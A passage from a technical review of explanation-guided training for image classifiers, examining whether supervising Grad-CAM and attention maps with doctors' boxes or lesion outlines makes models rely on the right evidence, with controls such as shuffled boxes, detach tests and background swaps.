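Neither remedy uses a map or a mask, and the simple one did almost as well as the elaborate one on the shifted data. A doctor can't draw a box around a patient's sex or age, so it is hard to see how an explanation loss could have specified the same correction.

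Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *SpurCon* with tubes and other devices on X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung, a shortcut that does have a location. An expert labelled a small number of images for the presence of a device, and software used those labels to estimate the rest. Accuracy in the worst-performing group of patients was 35.6% with ordinary training. Giving more weight to images with rare combinations of disease and device raised it to 71.0%. The researchers' own method, which also makes the features of images that differ only in the device more similar, reached 73.0%.

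## Training heat maps to match doctors' boxes and lesion outlines

In Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia experiment, most of the hottest pixels stayed outside the doctors' boxes whichever method they used. Newer methods move much more of the heat into the boxes, usually with little change in diagnostic performance. The models may have switched to better evidence, or only their maps may have changed. Testing which parts of the image the models rely on could distinguish these two explanations, but few of these studies include such a test.

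### A separate map for each finding

A chest X-ray can show several abnormalities at once, so *Learning from the Right Regions* computes a separate Grad-CAM map for each finding and compares it only with the boxes for that finding. If training compared a single map with all the boxes on an image, heat on an enlarged heart could count as evidence for fluid around the lungs. The researchers, Zubair Faruqui and Rahul Dubey, used 15,000 X-rays from VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection in which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality.

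The explanation loss takes four steps:

1. Rescale the map so that its coldest cell is 0 and its hottest is 1.
2. Discard the heat in every cell below 0.5.
3. Calculate the share of the remaining heat that lies outside the finding's boxes.
4. Average these shares over the images with that finding, then average over the findings.

If G is the remaining heat and M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 elsewhere, step 3 is

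penalty = 1 − Σᵢⱼ G(i, j) · M(i, j) / Σᵢⱼ G(i, j)

Step 4 keeps common findings from dominating training. Suppose a batch contains three images of enlarged hearts, each with a penalty of 0.1, and one image of a collapsed lung with a penalty of 0.9. A plain average over the four images is 0.3. Averaging within each finding first, then across the two findings, gives 0.5, so the collapsed lung has more influence.

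In the 3 × 3 map scored by hand earlier, only the cells with values 4 and 2 remain after step 2. Both are inside the box, so the penalty is zero even though they fill only half of it. Faruqui and Dubey wanted to let the map leave part of a box empty because the boxes include healthy tissue.

Other losses, such as those based on Dice overlap, do reward filling the box. Dice overlap is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. In the same example it is 2 × 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.67, and it reaches 1 only when all four cells in the box are hot. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (Wang, Uddin and Santosh, 2026) uses a Dice loss to train Grad-CAM maps when labelled images are scarce. The classifier averages the features of a few examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearest average. Its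 accuracy was 92% on brain MRI, 76% on VinDr-CXR and 62% on X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, higher in each case than without the masks. Rewarding a map for filling the mask is reasonable for the MRI scans, where the masks are tumour outlines, but less so for the X-rays, where they are boxes.

Wang and colleagues also use poor overlap, together with the model's uncertainty, to choose which images to add to the training set. With 680 images chosen this way, the model reached 76% accuracy, compared with 57% for images chosen at random. The method reduces the number of training images needed but doesn't save doctors time, because measuring the overlap requires a mask for every candidate image.

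### Better maps, similar diagnoses

Faruqui and Dubey trained one convolutional network and three transformers, each without the explanation loss and with that loss at ten different weights from 0.1 to 1. The table shows the share of all heat that fell inside the correct boxes on 1,500 test images, and the F1 score pooled over all findings.

| Network | Heat in boxes, no explanation loss | Heat in boxes, weight 0.1 | Heat in boxes, weight 1 | F1, no explanation loss | F1, weight 1 |
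|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 0.140 | 0.553 | 0.625 | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 | 0.433 | 0.551 | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 | 0.422 | 0.403 | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 | 0.446 | 0.570 | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The maps improved greatly, and most of the improvement came with the smallest weight. The F1 score rose for three networks and fell for one. For the same network, it also varied by about 0.02 to 0.04 depending on the weight, and most of the changes in the table are no larger than that. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so we can't tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

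At weight 1, ViT-B/32's recall rose from 0.594 to 0.688, but the share of its reported abnormalities that were correct fell from 0.675 to 0.561. Overall accuracy would hide much of this, because 1,060 of the 1,500 test images showed none of the 14 abnormalities. A model that never reported anything would therefore get every label right on 71% of images. ViT-B/16 scored 71.5% without the explanation loss and 73.6% with it.

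The loss also acted differently on the two kinds of network. In the convolutional network, it could adjust both the visual patterns behind a Grad-CAM map and their importance to the diagnosis. In the transformers, the researchers treated that importance as fixed when calculating how to improve the map, so the loss could directly change only where a pattern appeared and how strongly.

### Training and grading the same kind of map

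Wang and colleagues argue that clinicians can trust a prediction when Grad-CAM highlights the structures that experts use. That inference is weaker when the model was trained to produce such a map. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Grad-CAM is both the training target and the test, and the researchers acknowledge that better scores "do not by themselves establish causal faithfulness", meaning that the model might not be relying on the regions its maps highlight.

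Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, showed that training can change where a model's heat map falls. They trained a network on chest X-rays and then trained it further on images with radiologists' outlines. One version learned to put its Grad-CAM heat inside the outlines, and another outside them.

| Finding | Further training | AUC | Hit rate (hottest point inside) |
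|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | None | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Heat inside | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Atelectasis | Heat outside | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | None | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heat inside | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heat outside | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The two versions diagnosed an enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the area around the heart, equally well but with opposite maps. There are two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the AUCs which is right. One version may have learned to use the heart and the other something that predicts the diagnosis just as well. I'd guess it's more likely that both still used much of the same evidence and training had changed where the heat appeared on the maps.

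It may still matter whether a model is trained to put heat inside or outside the outlines. Baniecki and colleagues repeated the experiment with other kinds of heat map and three types of network. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the model trained to put heat inside had the higher AUC. Some differences were tiny, and in a few comparisons the model trained to put heat outside had a much higher AUC.

Another gap in the VinDr-CXR experiment is that the explanation loss applies only to findings that are present. When a finding is absent, the model can use anything in the image to lower that finding's score. ISNet's loss covered the maps for every class partly to prevent this. The grading of the maps is also limited to findings that are present. It includes findings the model missed, so a map can be graded well even when the model missed the finding. False alarms aren't graded because there is no box to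 compare their maps with.

The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so a shortcut that works throughout VinDr-CXR would not lower the F1 scores. Testing on images from an outside hospital would be a harder check on the diagnoses, as grading a different kind of map would be for the explanations.

### Changing the strength and the formula

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, had earlier compared seven versions of the loss at four weights, training a separate model for each of seven VinDr-CXR findings. As the weight rose from 0.25 to 1, median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly and the results became more variable, evidently because strong penalties harmed some models.

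Stronger penalties also raised the share of all heat that fell inside the doctors' boxes, but the map reached fewer of the boxes. A box counted as reached if at least 1% of its pixels were hot.

The share of the hottest pixels inside the boxes also fell, although the loss is meant to increase it. This may be partly because the rule for choosing those pixels keeps the hottest half of the map. A box covering 10% of the map can contain at most a fifth of that half, so the penalty can't fall below 0.8. The later study avoids this problem by keeping only cells at least half as hot as the hottest one.

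The seven versions differ in the score whose gradients Grad-CAM uses. Six use the difference between the outputs for disease and no disease. This difference is measured in logits or probabilities, and is left as it is, made positive or squared. Faruqui and Dubey found that the squared difference in logits gave the best maps, which they attribute to the smoother gradients of logits.

The algebra suggests another explanation. If d is the difference in logits, the difference in probabilities is tanh(d/2), and its gradient is the gradient of d multiplied by a single positive number for the whole image. That number also multiplies the Grad-CAM map, so it cancels when the map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the same reason, squaring d gives the same rescaled map as taking its absolute value. Apart from rounding, all six versions therefore impose the same penalty whenever the model favours disease,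 and the absolute and squared versions always do. Differences between the results of those two versions probably reflect chance in training, which is a good reason for caution about any study with one run per setting.

### A test of reliance on retinal lesions

Alghamdi, Alsolami and Saleh (2026), in *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, went further and tested reliance. Their model looks for four signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina: microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, haemorrhages, and hard and soft exudates, which appear as pale spots. It computes a separate attention map for each, on a 32 × 32 grid. The explanation loss is

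Σᵢ mᵢ · ln(mᵢ / aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the attention on cell i and mᵢ is the lesion mask, each scaled to add up to 1. The loss is zero when the attention and the mask match. If a lesion fills two cells equally and the attention on them is 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.51. Unlike the VinDr-CXR loss, this loss penalises a map that puts too little attention on part of the target, which makes more sense for outlines than for boxes.

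They trained on 832 images from two collections, DDR and TJDR, four times with the loss and four times without it. To measure alignment, they used a score called AUC-Judd, roughly the probability that a lesion pixel receives more attention than another pixel in the retina. The loss raised the average scores for each lesion type and collection from between 0.75 and 0.93 to between 0.95 and 0.996. Detection improved much less. Mean average precision rose by 0.013 on DDR, from 0.779, and by 0.023 on TJDR, from 0.855.

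To test whether the models relied on the pixels they attended to most, the researchers replaced those pixels with the average colour of the retina, in 20 steps, and tracked the predicted probability of the lesion. For all four lesions in both collections, the average fall was larger in models trained with the loss. For haemorrhages in DDR, it was 0.370 with the loss and 0.211 without it. The deletion results were significantly better with the loss for five of the eight combinations of lesion and collection.

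This is much better evidence than an alignment score, but the test removed the pixels that each model's own map highlighted, so the edits differed between models. The larger fall could mean that training made the model rely more on the lesions, or that the map became better at finding pixels the model already relied on. Erasing the doctor-outlined lesions from both models' images would distinguish between these explanations.

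The reverse test partly supports the second explanation. Alghamdi and colleagues started with a blurred image and restored the most-attended pixels first. For haemorrhages in DDR, the model trained without the loss scored slightly higher. Yet the first 10% of pixels restored using its map covered only 59% of the lesion area, and 17% of them lay outside the retina. For the model trained with the loss, the first 10% covered 82% of the lesion area.

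The researchers point out that, because earlier layers mix information across the image, the model can get information about a lesion from a distant cell. They suggest that the explanation loss makes it use cells at the lesion instead. They describe the classification loss as handling the prediction and the explanation loss as handling the explanation. If so, training may have changed where the model collects its evidence much more than it changed the evidence itself.

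A model can have well-aligned attention maps and still detect a lesion poorly, as the results for microaneurysms show. Their alignment score was 0.949 on TJDR and 0.952 on DDR, but the AUC for detecting them was 0.906 on TJDR and only 0.584 on DDR. Of the 101 DDR test images without microaneurysms, 100 contained haemorrhages, many of the same size and contrast as microaneurysms. The model attended to the right spots in images with microaneurysms, but its attention was partly drawn to lookalikes in images without them. The alignment score did not reflect this problem because it covers only images that contain the lesion.

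The model did well on photographs from collections outside its training set, with AUCs of about 0.96 for microaneurysms and hard exudates on one of them. However, the comparison with and without the explanation loss covers only DDR and TJDR, so the loss may not be the reason for these results. Despite good alignment, the model also did poorly on degraded images, and adding sensor noise to the TJDR images reduced its mean AUC to 0.539, close to chance.

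### Colon polyps and the cost of moving attention

In *Enhancing accuracy and explainability in colorectal lesion classification with attention-supervised Vision Transformers*, Carlini, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) trained six transformers to classify the shape of polyps in colonoscopy videos. They first trained only the attention, penalising the share of it that fell outside doctors' boxes, and then trained the whole model on the labels without that penalty. The table shows average results over ten runs for telling raised polyps from flat ones.

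| Model | Attention in box, ordinary training | Attention in box, trained attention | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, trained attention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.101 | 0.343 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.087 | 0.749 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.079 | 0.230 | 63.2 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.049 | 0.410 | 71.2 | 61.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.124 | 0.770 | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| DINOv2-L | 0.102 | 0.761 | 60.7 | 62.6 |

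Attention moved into the boxes in every model and stayed there after training on the labels alone. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in three. After attention training, ViT-B/32 did about as well as always answering "raised", which would score 54.5%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that patches 32 pixels wide are too coarse for tightly focused attention. On a harder task with three shapes, accuracy rose in all six models, by 0.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

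The test frames showed only ten polyps, so one unusual polyp could have a large effect on these figures. Repeating the training ten times reduces the effect of chance in training, but not the effect of having so few polyps. The study used no outside dataset and did not test the model on edited polyps.

After attention training, most models were more accurate on frames where over half of the attention was inside the box. For ViT-L/16 on the two-shape task, accuracy was 70.3% on those frames and about 47% on the rest. Carlini and colleagues propose using the share of attention inside the box as a measure of confidence. But calculating it requires a box, so a doctor or another model would first have to locate the polyp. The significance tests also treat frames of the same polyp as separate cases even though they resemble each other, which exaggerates the evidence.

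On the two-shape task, a rival method that used no boxes had the best alignment score, 0.879, with no measurable variation between runs. It trained ViT-B/16 to keep its Grad-CAM map stable when the image changed. Choosing a model by alignment score would have selected this one, even though its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.5% and Carlini and colleagues call its attention pattern degenerate.

### How much the doctors' marks contribute

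Even when accuracy improves, the annotations may not be the reason. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined a Dice loss on doctors' marks with a loss that needs no marks and penalises similarity between the attention maps for different diseases. They trained on 3,025 X-rays, tested on 553 from the same collection and averaged five runs.

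| Training | AUC (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1 | 68.2 |
| Doctors' marks | 88.4 | 66.9 |
| Distinct maps | 89.3 | 67.6 |
| Both | 89.3 | 69.4 |

Adding doctors' marks to the loss for distinct maps did not raise the AUC. It raised the F1 score by 1.8 points, but the standard deviations between runs were 1.2 and 1.9 points. Training with the marks alone gave a slightly higher AUC and a lower F1 score than ordinary training.

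The loss for distinct maps also has a drawback, because two diseases can occupy the same part of the lung and their maps should then overlap. Shu and colleagues show better alignment only in example images. They also added random noise to the test images, and the two versions with distinct maps held up best. Since the noise covers the whole image, this tests robustness and gives little evidence of which region the models rely on.

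### Loose boxes and disagreeing doctors

A target map is only as good as the annotations behind it. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, the mask includes every area that any reader boxed for a finding. One reader who boxes a large area can therefore enlarge the target, making it easier for the model to place heat inside it without finding the lesion.

Very small boxes cause the opposite problem. Suppose a box of 16 × 16 pixels lies inside a map cell that covers 32 × 32 pixels. The box fills only a quarter of the cell, so a map with all its heat in that cell would still score no more than about 0.25. Faruqui and Dubey found that training helped least with findings that had very small boxes, including pulmonary fibrosis and pleural thickening, and that the score could be near zero even when the heat was visibly close to the right structure. Some heat for enlarged hearts also landed on the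 black padding around the image.

Faruqui and Dubey describe their earlier loss as robust to noisy annotations because the heat need not fill the box. That helps when a box is too large, but not when it is misplaced or when a doctor marks only one of two lesions, because the loss then penalises heat on the unmarked disease. They did not test the method on deliberately corrupted boxes.

Precise outlines are not always correct either. Alghamdi and colleagues cite a review of one retinal dataset in which reviewers increased the marked area of hard exudates by about half and removed artefacts that annotators had labelled as haemorrhages. They also cite a study in which ordinary colour photographs showed only about 4% of the microaneurysms visible with an injected dye. An attention map that differs from the mask may therefore be highlighting a lesion the annotator could not see.

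More outlines may not be the most useful remedy. When Alghamdi and colleagues removed the outlines from half of their training images but kept the labels, alignment and detection barely changed. They also used all the outlines to train a U-Net, a network that draws lesion outlines directly. It traced the lesions more precisely but detected them slightly less well, with a mean AUC of 0.853 compared with 0.876.

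Zhang and colleagues tried to learn which annotators to trust. They enlarged or shrank doctors' outlines to simulate disagreement, then trained Grad-CAM maps on different combinations of the outlines. Their method, MAGI, generates missing outlines in each annotator's style and learns a weight for each annotator. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training target | Pancreatic tumours | Lung nodules |
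|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| One outline chosen at random | 86.4 | 66.8 |
| Consensus outline | 88.8 | 67.4 |
| MAGI | 90.0 | 69.0 |

How the outlines are combined evidently matters, at least with the small training sets used here (40 pancreas scans and 100 lung images). But the scans with pancreatic tumours came from one collection and those without from another, so the pancreas model may have learned partly to tell the collections apart. The same flaw produced shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors.

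MAGI's weights are also biased towards the annotator whose outlines already best match the model's own map, because they are trained to reduce the difference between the outlines and that map. That annotator may be the most careful one, or may make the same mistakes as the model.

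## Supervising one map and testing another

*Learning from the Right Regions* used Grad-CAM as both the training target and the test, so a better score was little indication of whether the model used better evidence. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used boxes to train an internal part of the network, then graded a Grad-CAM map that never entered the loss. If the boxes improve that map, something in the model besides the map must have changed.

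### A gate on the last feature maps

A convolutional network often averages its last feature maps over the whole grid and computes the class scores from the averages. Liang and colleagues put a gate before the averaging. If H(u) is the list of pattern strengths at grid cell u, then

M(u) = σ( v · H(u) + b )

class score = w · average over u of [ M(u) · H(u) ] + c

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a cell with a gate value of 0.9 keeps 90% of its strength and a cell with 0.1 keeps 10%. Training sets the gate's weights v, the class weights w and the constants b and c. All classes share one gate. Liang and colleagues call this box-guided evidence routing.

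The boxes affect training only through a loss on the gate:

gate loss = − ½ · (average of ln M(u) inside the box) − ½ · (average of ln(1 − M(u)) outside it)

If the gate is 0.8 everywhere inside the box and 0.2 everywhere outside, the loss is 0.22. The two halves of the loss give the box and the background equal weight, except when a box is extremely small or large. The loss approaches zero only if the gate opens across the whole box, including any background in its corners. The model needs boxes only during training.

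Grad-CAM uses the features as they are before the gate changes them, so the map being tested is partly separate from the one being trained. The separation is incomplete because the gate and the heat map are both built from weighted sums of the same pattern strengths, and training the gate can change the pattern strengths used in the heat map.

### Better maps of birds at the same accuracy

The main experiment used photographs of 200 bird species, with 5,994 for training and 5,794 for testing. The localisation score comes from *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020). Software keeps the part of the map above a threshold, draws the tightest box around each remaining area, and checks whether the best box reaches an IoU of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 with the true box. The score is the share of images that pass, averaged over the three IoU levels, using the best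 map threshold for each level. If 90%, 60% and 30% of images pass, the score is 0.6.

The table gives averages over three runs of a 50-layer network, ResNet-50. The middle rows are controls.

| Training | Accuracy | Localisation score | Share of heat in box | Hottest point in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.749 | 0.584 | 0.788 | 0.966 |
| Gate, earlier layers frozen | 0.731 | 0.597 | 0.794 | 0.976 |
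| Gate, boxes shuffled between images | 0.734 | 0.619 | 0.829 | 0.992 |
| Gate trained but not used to classify | 0.751 | 0.683 | – | – |
| Gate | 0.748 | 0.715 | 0.840 | 0.995 |
| Direct supervision of the heat map | 0.737 | 0.769 | 0.837 | 0.997 |

The gate raised the localisation score from 0.584 to 0.715 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On photographs of dogs, the score rose from 0.757 to 0.832, again with similar accuracy.

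With ordinary training, the hottest point was already inside the bird's box in 97% of images (last column), so much of this gain must be in how well the heat covers the bird. Choe and colleagues note that a classifier's map tends to highlight only the most distinctive parts of an object. A map that highlights just the beak gets a low localisation score even if the beak identifies the species. The new maps therefore outline birds better, but they do not necessarily give a better account of the evidence the classifier uses.

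Direct supervision gave the highest localisation score but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. With a weaker penalty, a single run of direct supervision gave almost the same results as the gate, with a localisation score of 0.710 and an accuracy of 0.748. The gate's main advantage is therefore that it allows a more informative test.

### What the controls rule out

In the frozen version, Liang and colleagues started from an ordinary model and trained only the gate and the final class weights. This raised the score by a tenth of the full gain, to 0.597. So the gate and new class weights could not have produced most of the improvement from unchanged features.

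The shuffled version gave each image the box of another image in its batch. The boxes kept their usual sizes and positions but no longer marked the right bird. Because birds are often near the middle of a photograph, a model could still benefit by favouring the middle. Shuffled boxes achieved about a quarter of the full gain, with a score of 0.619, so such a preference cannot explain most of the improvement in localisation.

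It may explain most of the improvement on the other two measures. Shuffled boxes produced about 80% of the rise in the share of heat inside the box and 90% of the rise in hits by the hottest point. Liang and colleagues also report that confident predictions with less than half their heat in the box fell from 1.24% of images to 0.06% with correct boxes and to 0.50% with shuffled ones, so shuffled boxes produced about 63% of the drop. A study that reports only these measures could easily credit accurate annotation with an effect that inaccurate annotation would also have had.

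In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) used a similar control when training a vision transformer on records of where people looked in everyday photographs. On all five measures, training on the correct records improved alignment more than training on records from the wrong images. But the wrong records still produced about half of the increase in the model's preference for living things over objects.

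The control that is most informative about the mechanism trained the gate with the same boxes and the same loss, but computed the class score from the ungated features. Its localisation score still reached 0.683, which was about three quarters of the full gain. Using the gate to classify added the remaining 0.032. The boxes therefore mainly changed the features that the gate and the classifier share, and the heat map reflected that change.

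Another version passed all features to the classifier at full strength and amplified them by up to half where the gate was open. It scored 0.714, practically the same as the exclusive gate. Background features can still contribute to the class score in both of these versions, yet the maps improve as much or nearly as much as with the exclusive gate, so a better map does not show that the background has lost its influence.

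### Removing the gate's imprint from the map

Grad-CAM computes how the class score would change if the features changed. In the gated model, the features affect the score directly and also by opening or closing the gate. For the simple network above, the heat before rescaling is

heat(u) = ReLU( μ · w · H(u) + β · v · H(u) )

The numbers μ and β are constant across an image. The first part applies the class weights to the features, and the second part is the gate's input without the constant b. If β is large and positive, the map meant to test the box-trained gate contains a copy of it.

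A made-up image with two cells, one showing a bird's wing and the other a branch, illustrates the effect. The class weights give 2 for the wing and 3 for the branch, and the gate's input is 2 for the wing and −2 for the branch, with b at zero. Up to a common scale factor, μ is 1 and β is 0.525, so the map gives the wing 3.05 and the branch 1.95. Without the second part, the values would be 2 and 3, and the branch would be hotter.

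In the detach test, Liang and colleagues recompute the map from the same trained model but treat the gate's values as fixed numbers when they take the gradient. This removes the second part without changing the prediction. The table gives localisation scores on the bird images for three networks.

| Network | Ordinary training | Gate | Gate, after detaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.584 | 0.715 | 0.712 |
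| Swin-T | 0.280 | 0.896 | 0.256 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.291 | 0.253 | 0.255 |

On ResNet-50 the gain remained, and the two maps were almost identical. Three other ways of computing the map, including one that uses no gradients, gave similar gains on this network, although all of them use the same features.

The gate's apparent benefit was largest on Swin-T, a vision transformer, but it disappeared after detaching, when the score fell from 0.896 to 0.256, below the 0.280 of ordinary training. The original map mostly reproduced the gate, with a correlation of 0.91 with the gate and −0.16 with the detached map. The high score therefore mostly measured how well the gate had learned the boxes. On ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, the gate lowered the score with or without detaching.

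The formula is exact only for networks that average the features and then apply a linear layer. In Swin-T, a normalisation step comes between the features Grad-CAM uses and those the gate uses. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* that such a map could be computed at several places in a transformer, and that the choice changes what the map means. They examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers, and most did not fully explain how they had adapted it.

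No type of network is reliably the safer choice. Knights's method worked on a transformer, but an equivalent procedure on ResNet-50 reduced alignment and cut accuracy from 80.3% to 68.7%.

Passing the detach test shows that the gate's gradient did not create the gain, but not which region the model relies on. In the two-cell example, the gate passes 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 from the wing and 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 from the branch. The detached map has a higher value on the branch, even though the wing contributes much more to the score.

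### Chest X-rays

Liang and colleagues repeated the comparison on two datasets with boxes drawn by radiologists, VinDr-CXR and the RSNA pneumonia data. Each model was a 121-layer convolutional network that produced a single abnormality score. They measured alignment only on test images with boxes.

| Dataset | Training | AUC | Localisation score | Share of heat in boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | Ordinary | 0.851 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
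| VinDr-CXR | Gate | 0.862 | 0.209 | 0.263 |
| VinDr-CXR | Direct supervision | 0.885 | 0.361 | 0.402 |
| RSNA | Ordinary | 0.985 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| RSNA | Gate | 0.988 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| RSNA | Direct supervision | 0.986 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

On VinDr-CXR, direct supervision gave clearly better maps than the gate. On RSNA, the two had similar localisation scores, but direct supervision put much more heat in the boxes. Their AUCs differed slightly, but three runs were too few to tell whether the differences were real. After detaching, the gate kept 78% of its localisation gain on VinDr-CXR and 94% on RSNA, so most of the improvement was not an imprint.

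The RSNA results also show that alignment can improve greatly while diagnosis barely changes. The ordinary model ranked patients almost perfectly, though only 19% of the heat in its maps fell inside the boxes. Direct supervision tripled that share but raised the AUC by only 0.001. Either the ordinary model's maps poorly showed the evidence it used, or evidence outside the boxes worked just as well in this collection.

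The gate helped least with the smallest lesions, where a clinician might most want help. In one RSNA run, it raised the share of heat in the boxes by 0.32 for the largest third of lesions but only 0.09 for the smallest third. In 181 of 1,422 images, the share of heat in the boxes rose while the best overlap fell.

An exploratory test on spine MRI, which used a different gate loss, had even more mixed results. The share of heat in the target rose from 0.057 to 0.108, but the hit rate of the hottest point fell from 0.308 to 0.140 and the localisation score fell from 0.163 to 0.046. A researcher could therefore report the same model as better or worse depending on which measure they chose.

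### Heat on the animal, answers from the background

The decisive test used photographs of cats and dogs. Liang and colleagues placed the animals on new backgrounds so that, in training, the type of background correlated with the species. They took the animals and backgrounds from separate sets of images so that no background could contain traces of the animal placed on it. They trained one model with the gate and another with direct supervision of the heat map.

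They then tested both models on equal numbers of each animal species, shown without backgrounds. They also counted how many predictions changed when they swapped the background behind an animal.

| Measure | Gate | Direct supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat in the animal's box | 0.348 | 0.615 |
| Localisation score | 0.235 | 0.503 |
| Accuracy on the animal alone | 0.50–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
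| Predictions changed by a background swap | 74% | 74% |

With direct supervision, most of the heat was on the animal. Yet the model could barely tell a cat from a dog without the background. Changing only the background changed about three quarters of its answers, but would have changed none if the model had used only the animal.

The result is less clear for the gate. Liang and colleagues describe both sets of maps as concentrated, but the gate's map had only about a third of its heat in the animal's box, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. They also give no results for an ordinary model on these images, so it is unclear whether either kind of supervision reduced reliance on the background.

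Accuracy on the animal alone has another weakness, because an image without a background is unlike anything in training and may confuse the model. The swap avoids this by keeping both an animal and a background in the picture. *Noise or Signal* (2020) combined such tests for everyday objects. It compared predictions on the original image, on the object with a random background, and on the background alone. This comparison separates images where the model needs the background from images where the background misleads it.

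Although these gaps limit the evidence on the benefit of supervision, the experiment still shows that a well-placed heat map does not rule out reliance on the background. The directly supervised model had such a map and relied on the background anyway.

An earlier experiment does include an ordinary model. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* trained a model to separate waterbirds from land birds when every training image showed the bird in its usual habitat. Supervising the maps with boxes on 1% of the images raised accuracy on waterbirds pictured on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is still not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

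### Why the corruption tests looked better

On the original bird photographs, the gate seemed to have made the model rely more on the bird. Liang and colleagues added noise or blur either inside the bird's box or everywhere else, using 1,000 test images. At the strongest setting, accuracy was as follows:

| Corrupted region | Ordinary training | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.711 | 0.720 |
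| Bird's box | 0.048 | 0.021 |

The gated model was slightly more accurate when the background was corrupted and less accurate when the bird was, as one would expect if it relied more on the bird. However, the background difference of 0.009 is well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.027). The difference for the bird's box is larger than that variation, but it could also mean that the gated model's features are less robust to noise and blur, regardless of where it gets its evidence.

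The corruption tests are consistent with the background swap because they started from a model that already relied little on the background. The ordinary bird model still got 71% of species right with a badly corrupted background, but only 5% with a badly corrupted bird. A background can narrow down 200 species but seldom identifies one. In the cat and dog images, the background was often enough to get the training label right, so the classification loss did little to reduce the model's reliance on it. When the background is a strong enough clue, a model can be somewhat more sensitive to the marked object than another model and still base most of its answers on the background.

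This can happen because the gate acts on late grid cells, and those over the animal already carry information from the rest of the image. Even if the gate closed every cell outside a dog and all the heat fell on the dog, the class score could still depend on the lawn behind it.

*Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2023) measured this leak by blocking the background at different stages. The models were trained on ordinary bird photographs and tested on photographs of the same species with replaced backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

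| Where the mask blocks the background | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.2 | 68.4 |
| After the last stage | 78.4 | 74.8 |
| After the second-last stage | 80.0 | – |
| In the image itself | 87.0 | 88.8 |

Earlier masking improved the model's performance on new backgrounds. Masking after the last stage, roughly where Liang and colleagues put their gate, gave less than a third of the benefit of masking the image itself.

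The leak remains even when the mask is perfect. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports that masking the input with the bird's true outline gave 97.2% accuracy in the worst-performing group, while masking late features with the same outline gave only 84.0%. The paper's method learns a mask from image labels, then hides everything outside it from a second network.

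They also tested this on X-rays for a collapsed lung, where a chest tube can reveal the diagnosis. In the hardest group of patients, a late mask had an AUC of 0.48, about chance, and their early mask had 0.66. Using doctors' boxes as the early mask raised this to 0.72. A learned mask can still carry information about the parts of the image it hides, because the network that produces it takes the whole image as input.

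Masking the input during training may not be enough if the model is later given complete images. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) tested a mask-trained model on images of everyday objects with swapped backgrounds. On unmasked images, its accuracy fell about as much as an ordinary model's. It lost less accuracy only when the test images were masked too.

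Someone choosing a method by its localisation score would have preferred a late gate to masking the input, although Aniraj and colleagues found that early masks protect much better against a change of background. In an earlier set of bird experiments, Liang and colleagues blacked out the background of the input images, and the localisation score barely moved, from 0.588 to 0.595. A late gate trained on the same boxes reached 0.668.

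## Random regions as a control in visual question answering

When Liang and colleagues trained on boxes from the wrong images, about a quarter of the gain in localisation remained. Researchers in visual question answering ran a similar control, measuring accuracy instead of localisation, and found that two well-known methods gained as much from wrong annotations as from correct ones.

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers questions about an image, such as "What is the man eating?" It can often do well without using the image. Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of questions that begin with "what sport". Masking parts of the image can't remove this shortcut, because it is in the question.

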